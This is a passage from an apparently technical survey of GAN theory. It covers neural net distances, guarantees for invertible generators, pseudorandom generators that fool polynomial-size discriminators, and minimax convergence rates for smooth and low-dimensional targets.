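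Let 𝒢 be the set of Gaussians in d dimensions with mean of length at most D and standard deviation between σ_min and σ_max in every direction. The discriminators are single ReLU neurons, max(v·x + b, 0), where v has length at most 1 and |b| is at most D.

These neurons can detect a difference in means. Let v be the unit vector pointing from one mean to the other. The average of v·x then differs between the two distributions by the distance between the means. Since v·x = max(v·x, 0) − max(−v·x, 0), the average output of at least one of these two neurons differs by at least half that distance.

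They can also detect a difference in covariance. Suppose both means are zero. Along any direction v, the data are Gaussian with some standard deviation s, and the average of max(v·x, 0) is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. The neuron's average output is therefore proportional to the spread in direction v, and maximising the gap over v finds the direction in which the two spreads differ most. If the means differ as well, a threshold halfway between them, with the right sign for v, gives a gap at least as large as when the means are equal.

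Combining the two cases, Bai and colleagues proved that

(σ_min / (2√(2πd) σ_max)) · W(μ, ν) ≤ d_F(μ, ν) ≤ W(μ, ν).

The loss of a factor of √d can actually occur. Take d = 3,072, let the target be N(0, I/d), and let the generator produce a Gaussian with twice the standard deviation. The Wasserstein distance is about 1, because every point has to move by roughly its own length. But the standard deviations in any one direction differ by only 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018, so the best neuron has a gap of just 0.0072. Using the length of x as the discriminator would recover the full distance, but every Lipschitz function of a single projection loses at least a factor of order √d.

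Even so, restricting the family of distributions greatly reduces the number of images needed. For the same kind of neuron and arbitrary distributions, Zhang and colleagues' bound required about 10³⁰⁷⁵ images to guarantee a bounded Lipschitz distance of 0.1. Among Gaussians whose standard deviations are within a factor of two of each other, guaranteeing a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 requires a neural net distance of about 0.00018. The sampling error is of order 1/√n, so about 30 million images are enough, ignoring constants.

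### The log-density ratio as a discriminator

For richer families, Bai and colleagues made sure that the discriminators include one particular function, f(x) = log(μ(x)/ν(x)). Its average under μ is KL(μ‖ν) and its average under ν is −KL(ν‖μ), so

d_F(μ, ν) ≥ KL(μ‖ν) + KL(ν‖μ).

In the cat-and-dog example, where the target is half cats and half dogs and the generator produces 90% cats, f is log(0.5/0.9) ≈ −0.588 on the cat and log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.609 on the dog. The average of f is 0.511 under the target and −0.368 under the generator. The difference between these averages, 0.879, is the sum of the two divergences.

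A transport inequality then bounds the Wasserstein distance in terms of the KL divergence. If every 1-Lipschitz function of a sample from μ has tails no heavier than a Gaussian with variance σ², then W(μ, ν)² ≤ 2σ² KL(ν‖μ). Gaussian noise passed through an L-Lipschitz generator meets this condition with σ = L. So for any family of such distributions, it is enough to find a small class of networks that computes the log-density ratio of every pair of members.

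This is easy for an exponential family, in which every density is proportional to exp(θ·T(x)) for a fixed list of measurements T(x). The log-ratio of two members is (θ₁ − θ₂)·T(x) plus a constant, so linear functions v·T(x) with v of length at most 1 are enough. For example, if each pixel is independently black or white with its own probability, T(x) is the list of pixels. Two such distributions are identical if each pixel has the same average under both.

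The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the measurements vary. Suppose the variance of v·T(x) lies between γ and β for every unit vector v and every member of the family, and no two images are more than D apart. Then d_F is at least a constant times (γ/(D√β))·W. The sampling error is of order √(E‖T(x)‖²/n).

For mixtures of k Gaussians, the discriminator needs to be a network with one hidden layer that computes the logarithm of a sum of k exponentials. If all the Gaussians have identity covariance and centres within D of the origin, then d_F ≥ W²/(D² + 1). If D and the smallest permitted mixture weight are fixed, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to kd.

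### Generators that can run backwards

The same approach works for neural generators if they are invertible, meaning that a second network can recover the noise vector z from the image G(z). In Bai and colleagues' family of generators, z has as many coordinates as the image. Every weight matrix is square and invertible, with limits on how much it can stretch or shrink a vector. The activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU, or another function whose slope is never close to zero.

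A one-dimensional example shows how a network can compute the log-density of a generator's output. Let z be a standard Gaussian number, and let G(z) be z when z is positive and z/2 when it is negative. For positive x, the log-density is −x²/2 plus a constant. For negative x, z = 2x and G compresses the noise by a factor of 2, so the log-density is −2x² + log 2 plus the same constant. To compute the log-density up to that constant, a network only has to invert G, multiply the square of the result by −1/2 and add the logarithm of the compression factor.

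With many coordinates and layers, the squeezing factor is the determinant of the inverse's matrix of derivatives, which is normally hard to compute. But each weight matrix contributes the same factor for every image, so a constant added at the output accounts for it. The activations contribute the logarithms of their slopes, which the network can compute as it inverts G layer by layer. If G has ℓ layers, a network with at most ℓ + 1 layers and of order ℓd² parameters can compute G's log-density. One more layer takes the difference between two such log-densities.

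The resulting guarantee is

W(μ, ν)² ≤ C (ε_train + √(d⁴ log n / (δ⁴n))),

where ε_train is the training score against an optimal discriminator, and δ is the smallest standard deviation of any noise coordinate. The guarantee covers targets with exponentially many modes, which an invertible network can produce. To bring W down to ε, training needs of order d⁴/(δ⁴ε⁴) images, ignoring logarithms. This is polynomial in d, but for d = 3,072 and δ = ε = 0.1 it is about 10²² images. The constant C can also grow exponentially with the number of layers.

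Invertible generators spread their output over the whole image space, but real images probably lie near a thin surface. Bai and colleagues therefore also considered injective generators. These have fewer noise coordinates than pixels, but never send two noise vectors to the same image. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two such distributions is usually infinite, because their surfaces barely overlap. The remedy is to blur both distributions with Gaussian noise of standard deviation β and use

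d̃(μ, ν) = min over β of √(d_F(μ^β, ν^β) + β log(1/β)).

The discriminators approximate the log-density of the blurred distribution. Nearly all the density at an image x comes from noise vectors that G maps close to x, so each discriminator approximately inverts G to find one such vector and approximates the contribution of the vectors around it by a Gaussian integral.

Up to constants, the Wasserstein distance W(μ, ν) is at most d̃(μ, ν), and a polynomial number of images is enough to estimate the underlying neural net distance. The bound in the other direction is weak, because d̃ can be as large as a polynomial in d times W^(1/6), plus a tiny extra term. Even when W is one millionth, W^(1/6) is 0.1, so a mediocre value of d̃ doesn't show that the generator is bad.

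### Tests on synthetic data

Bai and colleagues checked these ideas on problems small enough that they could calculate the true Wasserstein distance. They trained Wasserstein GANs on points from a circle and from a spiral in the plane, using generators and discriminators with two hidden layers of 50 units. To measure the neural net distance, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Both distances fell together during training, and after 10,000 steps the generated points were very close to the target curve. Their theorems don't cover either curve, so the relationship may hold more widely than they proved.

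In another experiment, an invertible two-layer network with random weights produced ten-dimensional data, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence could be estimated from exact densities. The divergence started between about 10 and 30 and fell below 1 in the best run. A penalty on the discriminator's gradient improved training considerably, and the neural net distance reflected the improvement. The ordinary training loss was a much worse guide, because training updates the generator long before the discriminator reaches its optimum.

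They also compared pairs of untrained generators whose weights differed only by small random amounts. The correlation between the logarithms of the neural net distance and the two-way Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.73. It was 0.75 with ordinary fully connected discriminators, so the special architecture may not be essential. The outliers were mostly pairs in which the random change had left a weight matrix close to non-invertible, a case the theorem excludes.

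Bai and colleagues conjecture that real GANs lack diversity because training doesn't reach a good enough score, not because the discriminators are too weak. Their experiments make this plausible for low-dimensional targets that the generator can represent, but photographs may be different. When an earlier project, Flow-GAN, trained invertible generators adversarially on real data, the Kullback-Leibler divergence became very large. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that an invertible network cannot generate real data, which would put photographs outside their strongest theorem.

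### Pseudorandom generators

Some restriction on the generator is probably necessary. Bai and colleagues noted that arbitrary networks can probably compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Chen and colleagues formalised this concern in a theorem.

A pseudorandom generator is a fixed function that turns m random bits into a longer string of d bits. It is secure if every polynomial-size circuit has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing its output from d independent coin flips, meaning that the advantage shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial. Cryptographers use such functions so that they can use a short secret key in place of a long random one. The function can output at most 2^m of the 2^d possible strings, so its output distribution is very far from uniform, but efficient tests can't detect this.

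Chen and colleagues assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. Each output bit of such a generator depends on only a constant number k of its m input bits, while the output length grows like m^c for some c > 1. The main candidate, proposed by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich, selects k random input positions for each output bit and applies the same rule to the bits there. One popular rule takes five bits, each written as +1 or −1, and outputs x₁x₂x₃ · (x₄ AND x₅).

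Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but the evidence is substantial. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that several broad families of algorithms cannot break Goldreich's construction. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) shows that, for suitable rules, the construction is also secure against tests that read the output as a stream with limited memory. In *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions*, Tan and Vasudevan (2025) proved that if these functions are hard to invert, related functions with shorter outputs are hard to distinguish from random, up to a small advantage. Their result covers every rule that uses a constant number of bits.

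Some researchers had conjectured that certain rules are secure whenever the chosen input positions overlap little enough, a property called expansion. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) refutes the conjecture for a prominent rule.

According to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, requires exponential time. This does not refute the assumption about local pseudorandom generators. They only have to resist attacks of polynomial size, so an attack slightly faster than exponential doesn't break them.

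### A small generator that passes every efficient test

A small network can compute each output bit of a local function, because the bit depends on only k input bits. For two bits written as ±1, for example, the product x₁x₂ equals max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(−x₁ − x₂, 0) − 1. In general, each output bit needs a ReLU network whose depth, size and Lipschitz constant depend on k but not on m. Chen and colleagues need locality because it keeps the generator far simpler than the discriminators it fools. An arbitrary pseudorandom generator can also be written as a network, but its Lipschitz constant may grow exponentially with depth, which would make the generator more powerful than its discriminators.

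Suppose the average value of some ReLU discriminator of polynomial size and Lipschitz constant differed noticeably between the output and coin flips. Since the discriminator is Lipschitz, its values concentrate around their average under both distributions, so they must exceed some threshold noticeably more often under one distribution than under the other. A polynomial-size circuit can check whether a value exceeds that threshold, and this circuit would break the pseudorandom generator. Under the assumption, no such discriminator exists.

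Yet the output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance. Suppose the generator stretches m bits to d = 2m. It can produce at most 2^m = 2^(d/2) of the 2^d possible strings. About 2^(d·h(ρ)) strings differ from a given one in at most a fraction ρ of their bits, where

h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

At most about 2^(d/2 + d·h(ρ)) strings therefore lie within that range of some output. This is a vanishing share of all 2^d strings as long as h(ρ) is below ½, which holds for ρ below about 0.11. So a typical random string differs from every possible output in at least about 11% of its bits.

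With m = 1,000, that is about 220 bits out of 2,000. If we scale the strings to length 1, nearly all the mass has to move by at least about 0.66, while two independent random strings are about 1.41 apart. The generator has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, far more than the finite lists that fool a discriminator of fixed size contain, but they make up at most one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of all 2,000-bit strings.

Chen and colleagues extended the result to continuous data by reading groups of output bits as the binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers look uniformly distributed, and a further network turns them into the desired kind of data. They also used a steep ramp at the input to convert each Gaussian noise value to −1 or +1, except in the rare case that the value is very close to zero.

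The target can be any distribution that a constant-depth ReLU network of polynomial size and Lipschitz constant produces from uniform noise, provided that no distribution on 2^m points is within a constant Wasserstein distance of the target. The paper proves that random leaky ReLU networks whose layers grow steadily wider usually produce such targets, so the theorem covers more than artificial strings of bits.

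The failure occurs even with unlimited data and the best discriminator of polynomial size, and even when another small generator could match the target exactly. The pseudorandom generator scores almost as well against the discriminators as the exact one does, so minimising the score barely favours the exact generator.

### The link to circuit lower bounds

Chen and colleagues show that proving the negative result without a cryptographic assumption would be hard, even for quite weak discriminators. Suppose an explicit generator turned m uniform numbers into a constant times m log m numbers. An assumption-free proof that its output fools all constant-depth ReLU networks with polynomial Lipschitz constants and slightly more than linear size would imply TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a major separation in complexity theory. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates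 can solve, where a threshold gate checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a fixed value. NC¹ allows circuits of ordinary logic gates whose depth grows logarithmically.

The argument starts by converting the generator's inputs and outputs to bits and defining a function that is 1 on every string the generator can produce and −1 on all others. A threshold circuit that computed this function well could distinguish generated strings from random ones. Since a ReLU network can simulate such a circuit at similar depth and size, a proof that no ReLU network can distinguish the strings also proves that no such circuit computes the function. Such proofs are rare, and according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), a superpolynomial lower bound for general TC⁰ circuits was still a central open problem.

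Researchers have made more progress with other tests. *Exponential Correlation Bounds for Polynomials* (2026) constructs pseudorandom functions that provably fool constant-depth circuits with parity gates, which check whether the number of 1s among their inputs is odd. But these circuits lack the threshold gates that ReLU networks can simulate.

### An experiment with Goldreich's generator

Chen and colleagues also tried to detect a pseudorandom generator by ordinary training. They used Goldreich's construction with the five-bit rule to stretch 50 bits to 200, then trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, to distinguish the output from coin flips. On fresh samples, all four had a slightly worse loss than a constant answer of ½, even though the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is provably large.

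The experiment shows that standard training didn't find a good test, but it doesn't rule out that one exists. A 50-bit seed has only about 10¹⁵ possible values, so a program with enough computing time could try them all and check whether any reproduces a given string. *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (2021) describes much faster attacks on the same rule, which reduce confidence in it for small seeds. The theorem concerns large m, so these attacks don't contradict it, but they limit what a 50-bit experiment can show.

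### Why invertibility makes the difference

The positive and negative results are consistent because a pseudorandom generator can't be efficiently invertible. A network that could recover the seed from an output could serve as a discriminator by computing a candidate seed for a string, running the generator on that seed and checking whether the string reappears. It would always reappear for generated strings and almost never for random ones. In Bai and colleagues' family, inverting the generator is about as easy as running it, which lets a small network compute the density.

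Bai and colleagues require activation functions whose slopes are bounded away from zero. The generators in Chen and colleagues' theorem violate this assumption at the first layer. The ramp that converts Gaussian noise to bits is flat almost everywhere, so it sends whole regions of noise vectors to the same output.

The discriminators needed to verify that a generator matches its target depend heavily on the generator family. For example, the target could be a sequence of independent coin flips, or equivalently an image with independent black and white pixels. Linear discriminators are enough if the generator can produce only distributions with independent pixels. But under the cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-size discriminator is enough for the same target if the generator can be any constant-depth ReLU network of polynomial size.

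Many ordinary image generators use plain ReLUs, which send all negative values to zero, so Bai and colleagues' guarantees don't apply to them as they stand. But losing some information about the noise doesn't make a network pseudorandom. For generators between these two cases, neither theorem settles whether a low score implies Wasserstein closeness.

### Does the undetectable failure matter?

Chen and colleagues constructed their bad generator by hand and consider it quite unlikely that natural training would ever produce one. Gradient training may favour simpler generators, but their theorem doesn't address optimisation. Trained GANs also tend to fall well short of the near-perfect scores that the theorem is about, since Bai and colleagues mention that a well-trained discriminator can often distinguish GAN samples from real data. The theorem therefore limits what we could conclude from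 a perfect score, but it doesn't explain the low diversity that researchers have measured.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Wasserstein closeness may be too strong a goal. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish generated data from real data, any application that runs in polynomial time should work equally well on both. For example, a scientist who averages a Lipschitz quantity would get nearly the right answer, provided that a polynomial-size network can compute the quantity. The function that exposes the pseudorandom generator is the distance from a string to the generator's nearest possible output, and under the assumption no such network can compute it.

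This is a good reason not to worry about a truly pseudorandom generator, but it offers little reassurance about a GAN that has only fooled its own discriminator. Training tests the generator against one architecture, and a larger network may easily detect what that architecture misses, such as output drawn from a fixed list of images. To rely on Chen and colleagues' argument, a developer would need evidence that the generator also fools the much larger class of tests that later users might run. The link to circuit lower bounds suggests that proving this unconditionally would be extremely difficult, even for networks of constant depth.

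## Rates of convergence for GAN estimators

A discriminator of fixed size cannot detect some differences between the generated and target distributions, however many training images are used. Statisticians therefore let both networks grow with the training set and calculate the rate of convergence, which is how fast the generated distribution approaches the target. At a rate of n^(−1/2), where n is the number of training images, quadrupling n halves the error once n is large. The minimax rate for a class of targets is the fastest rate that any method, adversarial or not, can guarantee for every target in the class.

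GANs can achieve minimax rates in several settings, including in Wasserstein distance. But if the class of target distributions contains every distribution on a cube, a generator that only reproduces its training set also achieves the minimax rate. Achieving a minimax rate shows that a generator does more than reproduce its training set only if the targets are smooth and the generator exploits that smoothness.

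### Five sources of error

Let F be the class of discriminators and H the class of test functions that defines the final error. *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* bounds the final error by what statisticians call an oracle inequality, which splits it into parts that one can study separately. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* restates the inequality. If ν_n is the distribution of the trained generator, then

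d_H(μ, ν_n) ≤ 2a_D + a_G + e_data + 2e_noise + η.

- **a_D** is the discriminators' approximation error. For each test function in H, take the discriminator that imitates it best and find the largest difference between their outputs on any image. The worst case over H is a_D.
- **a_G** is the generators' approximation error, the smallest neural net distance d_F(μ̂, ν) from the training set that any generator of the chosen size can reach.
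- **e_data** is the error from having only n images. It is the smaller of d_F(μ, μ̂) and d_H(μ, μ̂).
- **e_noise** is the error from training on m fixed noise vectors, and is zero with unlimited fresh noise.
- **η** is the optimisation error.

The proof first replaces each test function with a discriminator within a_D of it. This changes the average under each distribution by at most a_D, so the gap between the two averages changes by at most 2a_D. Therefore, d_H is at most d_F + 2a_D.

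The triangle inequality then inserts the training set between the target and the generator:

d_H(μ, ν_n) ≤ d_H(μ, μ̂) + d_H(μ̂, ν_n) ≤ d_H(μ, μ̂) + d_F(μ̂, ν_n) + 2a_D.

Taking the two steps in the opposite order gives the same bound with d_F(μ, μ̂) in place of d_H(μ, μ̂). Both bounds hold, so e_data can be the smaller of the two distances.

The remaining term, d_F(μ̂, ν_n), is the quantity that training minimises. It is at most a_G + η with fresh noise and at most a_G + 2e_noise + η with fixed noise vectors.

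| Term | Larger discriminator | Larger generator | More images |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_D | Falls | No effect | No effect |
| a_G | Can rise | Falls | Can rise, since there are more points to fit |
| e_data | Can rise, but never above d_H(μ, μ̂) | No effect | Falls |
| e_noise | Can rise | Can rise | No effect, but falls with more noise vectors |
| η | May rise, if training gets harder | May rise, if training gets harder | May rise, if training gets harder |

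Because d_H(μ, μ̂) caps e_data, even a discriminator far too large for Arora and colleagues' theorem does no harm to this term.

Here, the generator's approximation error, a_G, is its distance from the training set, whereas Zhang and colleagues' bound uses its distance from the target. A generator can therefore reduce a_G to zero by memorising the training set.

### The theorem for arbitrary targets

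The theorem that follows from this inequality uses test functions of smoothness γ. For γ = 1, the resulting IPM is the bounded Lipschitz distance, and on the unit cube the Wasserstein distance is at most √d times as large. For γ = 2, the slope must also change gradually, so there are fewer test functions and the distance is weaker. Both works call the smoothness of the test functions β, so they write the rate as n^(−β/d). From here on, β denotes the smoothness of the target, as in most research on smooth targets, and γ denotes that of the test functions.

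For any distribution μ on the d-dimensional unit cube, the expected error is at most

η + C · max(n^(−γ/d), n^(−1/2)),

with an additional factor of log n if γ is exactly d/2. The constant C does not depend on n.

This rate comes from e_data. The proof counts how many functions it takes to approximate every member of H to within ε. The logarithm of this covering number grows like ε^(−d/γ), because rough functions of many variables come in enormous variety. Adding up the sampling errors from coarse to fine resolution gives, up to constants,

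e_data ≤ δ + n^(−1/2) ∫ ε^(−d/(2γ)) dε, with ε running from δ to ½,

for any resolution δ at which one chooses to stop. If γ is larger than d/2, the integral stays finite as δ shrinks to zero, which leaves n^(−1/2). If γ is smaller, the finest details dominate, and the two terms balance at δ = n^(−γ/d).

The networks have to be large enough that the other terms do not exceed this one. A ReLU discriminator can approximate every test function to within about n^(−γ/d) if its width times its depth is of order √n log² n. For γ = 1 and constant depth, its Lipschitz constant may have to be as large as n log² n, even though the functions it approximates are 1-Lipschitz.

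The generator needs on the order of n weights and takes a single random number z as input. The construction divides the real line into n intervals of nearly equal probability, separated by tiny gaps. The generator outputs the i-th training image on the i-th interval and interpolates linearly between consecutive images across each gap. A ReLU network can compute this function exactly because it is piecewise linear. Almost every output is then a training image, and the rest are blends of two.

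For CIFAR-10, the narrowest network that the construction allows has 12 hidden layers of 21,505 units each and about 5 billion weights, over 30 times the number of pixel values in the training set.

If the noise vectors are fixed, the theorem requires m to be of order n^(2+2γ/d) log⁶ n. For CIFAR-10 with γ = 1, this is about 4 × 10¹⁵, including a factor of 1.6 million from log⁶ n.

This positive result for Wasserstein distance is compatible with Chen and colleagues' pseudorandom generators, which fool every discriminator of polynomial size. At a rate of n^(−1/d), reducing the error to 0.1 requires about 10^d images and a discriminator whose width times depth is around 10^(d/2). Such a discriminator is exponentially large in d, so their theorem does not cover it.

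### Replay is optimal too

The generator in this theorem is large enough to reproduce the training set, which brings its training score arbitrarily close to perfect. A generator that does this therefore satisfies the theorem. Its error, d_H(μ, μ̂), has the same rate as the bound for the GAN. *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* states that the GAN converges at least as fast as the empirical distribution when both networks are large enough.

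The rate is also minimax in Wasserstein distance when d is at least 3, meaning that no method has a faster worst-case rate. We can see why by dividing the cube into n equal cells, each with side n^(−1/d) and probability 1/n. Within each cell, the target puts all its mass at one of two points, chosen by a coin flip. After n draws, about 37% of the cells contain no training example. Any method can only guess which point holds the mass in those cells, so it misplaces a substantial share of the total mass by a distance of order n^(−1/d).

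Replaying the training data does no worse because the data contain all the available information about such a target. Knowing about one cell doesn't help predict another, so there is no pattern to learn. The class of all distributions on the cube includes many targets like this, and a minimax guarantee has to cover the worst of them. Minimax optimality over this class therefore doesn't distinguish a GAN that has learned the distribution from one that has stored its training data.

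*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* describes a version that limits the discriminator's weight norms instead of its size. With a norm bound of order n^((d+1)/d), the discriminator can be arbitrarily wide and the rate stays the same. The proof again makes a_G vanish and uses d_H(μ, μ̂) for the data error.

### Smooth targets

If the target has a smooth density, the training examples in one region do carry information about neighbouring regions. Liang (2021), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, considers densities on the unit cube with smoothness β, which roughly means that they have β well-behaved derivatives. The minimax rate for test functions of smoothness γ is then

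max(n^(−(β+γ)/(2β+d)), n^(−1/2)).

Liang established the lower bound in an early draft in 2017 and credits Singh and co-authors with first deriving the matching upper bound in 2018.

The exponent comes from balancing the error due to blurring against the sampling error. Spreading each training point over a region of width h changes the density by an amount of order h^β. Averaging against a smooth test function reduces the effect by another factor of h^γ, so the blurring error is of order h^(β+γ). The sampling error is about n^(−1/2) h^(γ−d/2) if γ is below d/2. The two errors are equal at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives the rate n^(−(β+γ)/(2β+d)). Without any smoothness (β = 0), h is n^(−1/d), about the spacing between the training points, and the rate returns to n^(−γ/d).

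When d = 20, β = 10 and γ = 1, the minimax exponent is 11/40 = 0.275, while the exponent for the empirical distribution is 1/20 = 0.05. If we ignore constants, a million examples give an error of 0.02 for the best estimator and 0.5 for the empirical distribution. To halve the error, the best estimator needs 12 times as many examples and the empirical distribution needs about a million times as many.

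When d is at least 3, a generator that can output only n images, whether or not they are the training images, cannot improve on the rate n^(−1/d) here. Balls of radius r around N points fill a volume of at most a constant times N·r^d. If the density is bounded, most of the target's mass therefore lies further than about N^(−1/d) from every point on a list of length N. A generator that achieves an error of n^(−0.275) in 20 dimensions must then have at least n^5.5 distinct outputs, up to a constant factor, which is 10³³ for a million training examples. In this setting, a fast rate does imply that the generator produces far more than its training examples.

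But these numbers apply at very large n. In the example with a million points, the best blurring width is about 0.7, which is most of the way across the cube. A density also has to be very smooth to escape the effect of dimension because, as Liang points out, β + γ has to grow in proportion to d.

Liang reports a later finding that when γ is below d/2, estimating the distance between two unknown smooth distributions is as hard as estimating the distributions themselves, up to logarithmic factors. A held-out set of ordinary size may therefore be too small to confirm that a generator has reached the theorem's error bound, even when the distributions are smooth.

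### Getting a GAN to use the smoothness

For a GAN trained on the raw examples with the full class of smooth test functions as its discriminators, Liang proves only the rate achieved by replaying the training examples, n^(−γ/d) or log n/√n, plus the error of the best available generator. The bound improves to the minimax rate if a suitably smoothed version of the training set replaces the empirical distribution μ̂. *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* explains the difference for its own very large generators, which match the empirical distribution even though it is not smooth when the target is.

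Liang suggests adding Gaussian noise to each batch of images, which practitioners already do under the name "instance noise". This smooths the data but generally leaves an error of order h², however smooth the density is. Achieving the full rate for very smooth targets requires kernels that are negative in places, which adding noise can't reproduce.

The smoothed version also needs an extremely large generator when combined with the general-purpose construction above. For d = 20, β = 10 and γ = 1, the theorem in *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* allows the number of weights to grow like n^115. Such a theorem shows that an adversarial estimator can reach the rate, but it doesn't help in designing one.

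### Networks smaller than the training set

Belomestny, Moulines and colleagues (2021), in *Rates of convergence for density estimation with generative adversarial networks*, get a fast rate without smoothing the data, by keeping both networks small. They analyse the original logarithmic objective and measure the error by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Their target is the distribution of g(U), where U is uniform on the d-dimensional unit cube and g is an invertible map from the cube to itself with smoothness β + 1, for β above 2. The map may stretch or shrink distances by at most a factor Λ. With high probability, the trained generator satisfies

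JS(μ, ν_n) ≤ C · (log n / n)^(2β/(2β+d)),

up to a term of order 1/n. They also prove that no estimator can improve the exponent.

Let q be the total number of weights in the two networks. Biau and colleagues had earlier bounded the sampling error by √(q/n), treating the score as equally noisy for every generator. Belomestny and colleagues use the fact that the noise shrinks near the solution. When ν is close to μ, the best discriminator outputs nearly ½ for every image, so the logarithm of its output varies little between images and its average can be estimated more accurately. The sampling error is then closer to √(x·q/n), where x is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If x is no larger than this error, it is at most q/n, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

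Similarly, a discriminator that differs from the optimal one by ε lowers the score by only about ε², because the score's first derivative is zero at its maximum. A network with q weights can approximate functions of smoothness β to within q^(−β/d), so approximation error contributes a term of q^(−2β/d). This term equals q/n when q = n^(d/(2β+d)), which makes both n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

For d = 20 and β = 10, q is of order √n, so with a million training points the networks need only around a thousand weights, ignoring constants. The training set contains 20 million numbers, so a generator of this size cannot store it. Belomestny and colleagues also restrict the generator to smooth, invertible maps, which rules out concentrating the output near isolated points. Replaying the training points could not meet the bound anyway, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the replayed distribution and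 a target with a density is log 2 for every n.

The constants in the bound can be very large. With Λ = 2 and d = 20, the densities of the target and the generator can differ by a factor of 2⁴⁰, so the discriminator's outputs must be able to come within about 10⁻¹² of 0 and 1. One constant in the proof grows with the inverse square of that margin and exceeds 10²⁴. The theorem shows how the error scales for large n, but its bound is too large to be useful for a dataset of a million points.

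The total variation distance is at most √(2·JS), so its convergence rate here has the exponent β/(2β+d), which is 0.25 in the example. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* reports that Oko and co-authors proved the same exponent for diffusion models, under somewhat different conditions on the density. Worst-case rates for smooth densities therefore give no reason to prefer either kind of model.

Liang also considers a target that the generator can produce exactly. The generator has L layers of d leaky ReLU units with invertible weight matrices, and the discriminator has two more layers and can compute the log-ratio of any two of the generator's densities. If training uses at least as many noise vectors as images, the expected squared total variation distance is at most of order

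√(d²L² log(dL) · log n / n).

Reaching a distance of ε therefore takes about d²L²/ε⁴ images, ignoring logarithms. Bai and colleagues' guarantee for invertible generators grew like d⁴ and required limits on how much each weight matrix could stretch or shrink a vector. Liang's guarantee does not need those limits. Its dependence on d² is close to the best possible, because estimating a Gaussian with an unknown covariance takes on the order of d² samples.

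Liang recommends choosing the two networks together. A larger discriminator detects more bad generators but has a larger sampling error. A larger generator can come closer to the target, but it can also produce more distributions far from the target that the discriminator can't tell apart from it. Liang suggests starting with the smallest generator class that contains the target, although nobody knows what that class is for photographs, and then choosing a discriminator just rich enough to compare its members.

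### Data near a low-dimensional set

The exponents so far depend on d, the number of coordinates. A 32-by-32 colour image has d = 3,072, so n^(−1/d) is 0.996 at n = 50,000, and halving it would take 2^3072 times as many images. The Gaussian example had the same problem. The intrinsic dimension d* reflects the much smaller number of ways in which photographs vary. A set has intrinsic dimension d* if halving the radius of small balls multiplies the number needed to cover it by 2^(d*), regardless of the dimension of the space it lies in.

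*An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* proves that d* can replace d in the rate. The target is a random point on a set of dimension d* plus independent noise with total variance V. For γ = 1, the error is at most

η + 2√V + C · max(n^(−1/d*), n^(−1/2)) · log n.

This is a huge improvement, but convergence can still be very slow. If d* is 20, the main factor n^(−1/d*) is 0.58 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 0.50 for the 1.28 million of ImageNet. Halving the error takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much data, which starting from ImageNet would be 1.3 trillion images. The argument with cells and coin flips also works within a set of dimension d*, so without further assumptions about the target no method can do fundamentally better, and replay does just as well.

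The noise term can be large even when the noise in each pixel value is small, because V is the sum of the variances of all the pixel values. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 3,072 pixel values gives V = 0.31 and 2√V = 1.1, which is larger than n^(−1/d*) for CIFAR-10.

The original dimension d also affects the size of the networks. The discriminator's width times its depth is of order n^(d/(2d*)), up to logarithms, which is n^77 for d = 3,072 and d* = 20. If the noise vectors are fixed, the theorem requires more than n^230 of them. The theorem therefore shows that the amount of data needed can depend on d* alone, but only for networks too large to build.

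### Smooth distributions on a surface

Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks Are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, combine low dimension with smoothness. Their target is the distribution of g(U), where U is uniform on a d*-dimensional torus (a cube whose opposite faces are joined) and g is a map of smoothness β + 1 into a space with any number of coordinates. They prove that a GAN achieves the rate

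max(n^(−(β+γ)/(2β+d*)), n^(−1/2)),

up to logarithms, for every γ between 1 and β + 1. Tang and Yang had shown in 2023 that no method can do better. For d* = 20, β = 10 and γ = 1, the exponent is again 0.275, now for data with any number of pixels.

Earlier GAN rates were slower than this. Stéphanovitch and colleagues report that Chae's 2022 result for the Wasserstein distance has the exponent β/(2β+d*), or 0.25 in the example. A 2020 result by Chen and co-authors covers densities on the full space with convex support. For the same values with d = 20, its exponent is 1/22, or 0.045, which is even lower than the 0.05 for replay.

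Stéphanovitch and colleagues avoid the need to smooth the data by choosing a discriminator class much smaller than the class of all smooth functions. These discriminators can hardly distinguish a finite set of points from a smooth distribution, so training does not pull the generator towards the individual images. In Arora and colleagues' corollary, the same weakness meant that discriminators could not distinguish a fixed list of images from the target distribution. It does no harm here because the generators are smooth maps with bounded derivatives and can't represent a long arbitrary list.

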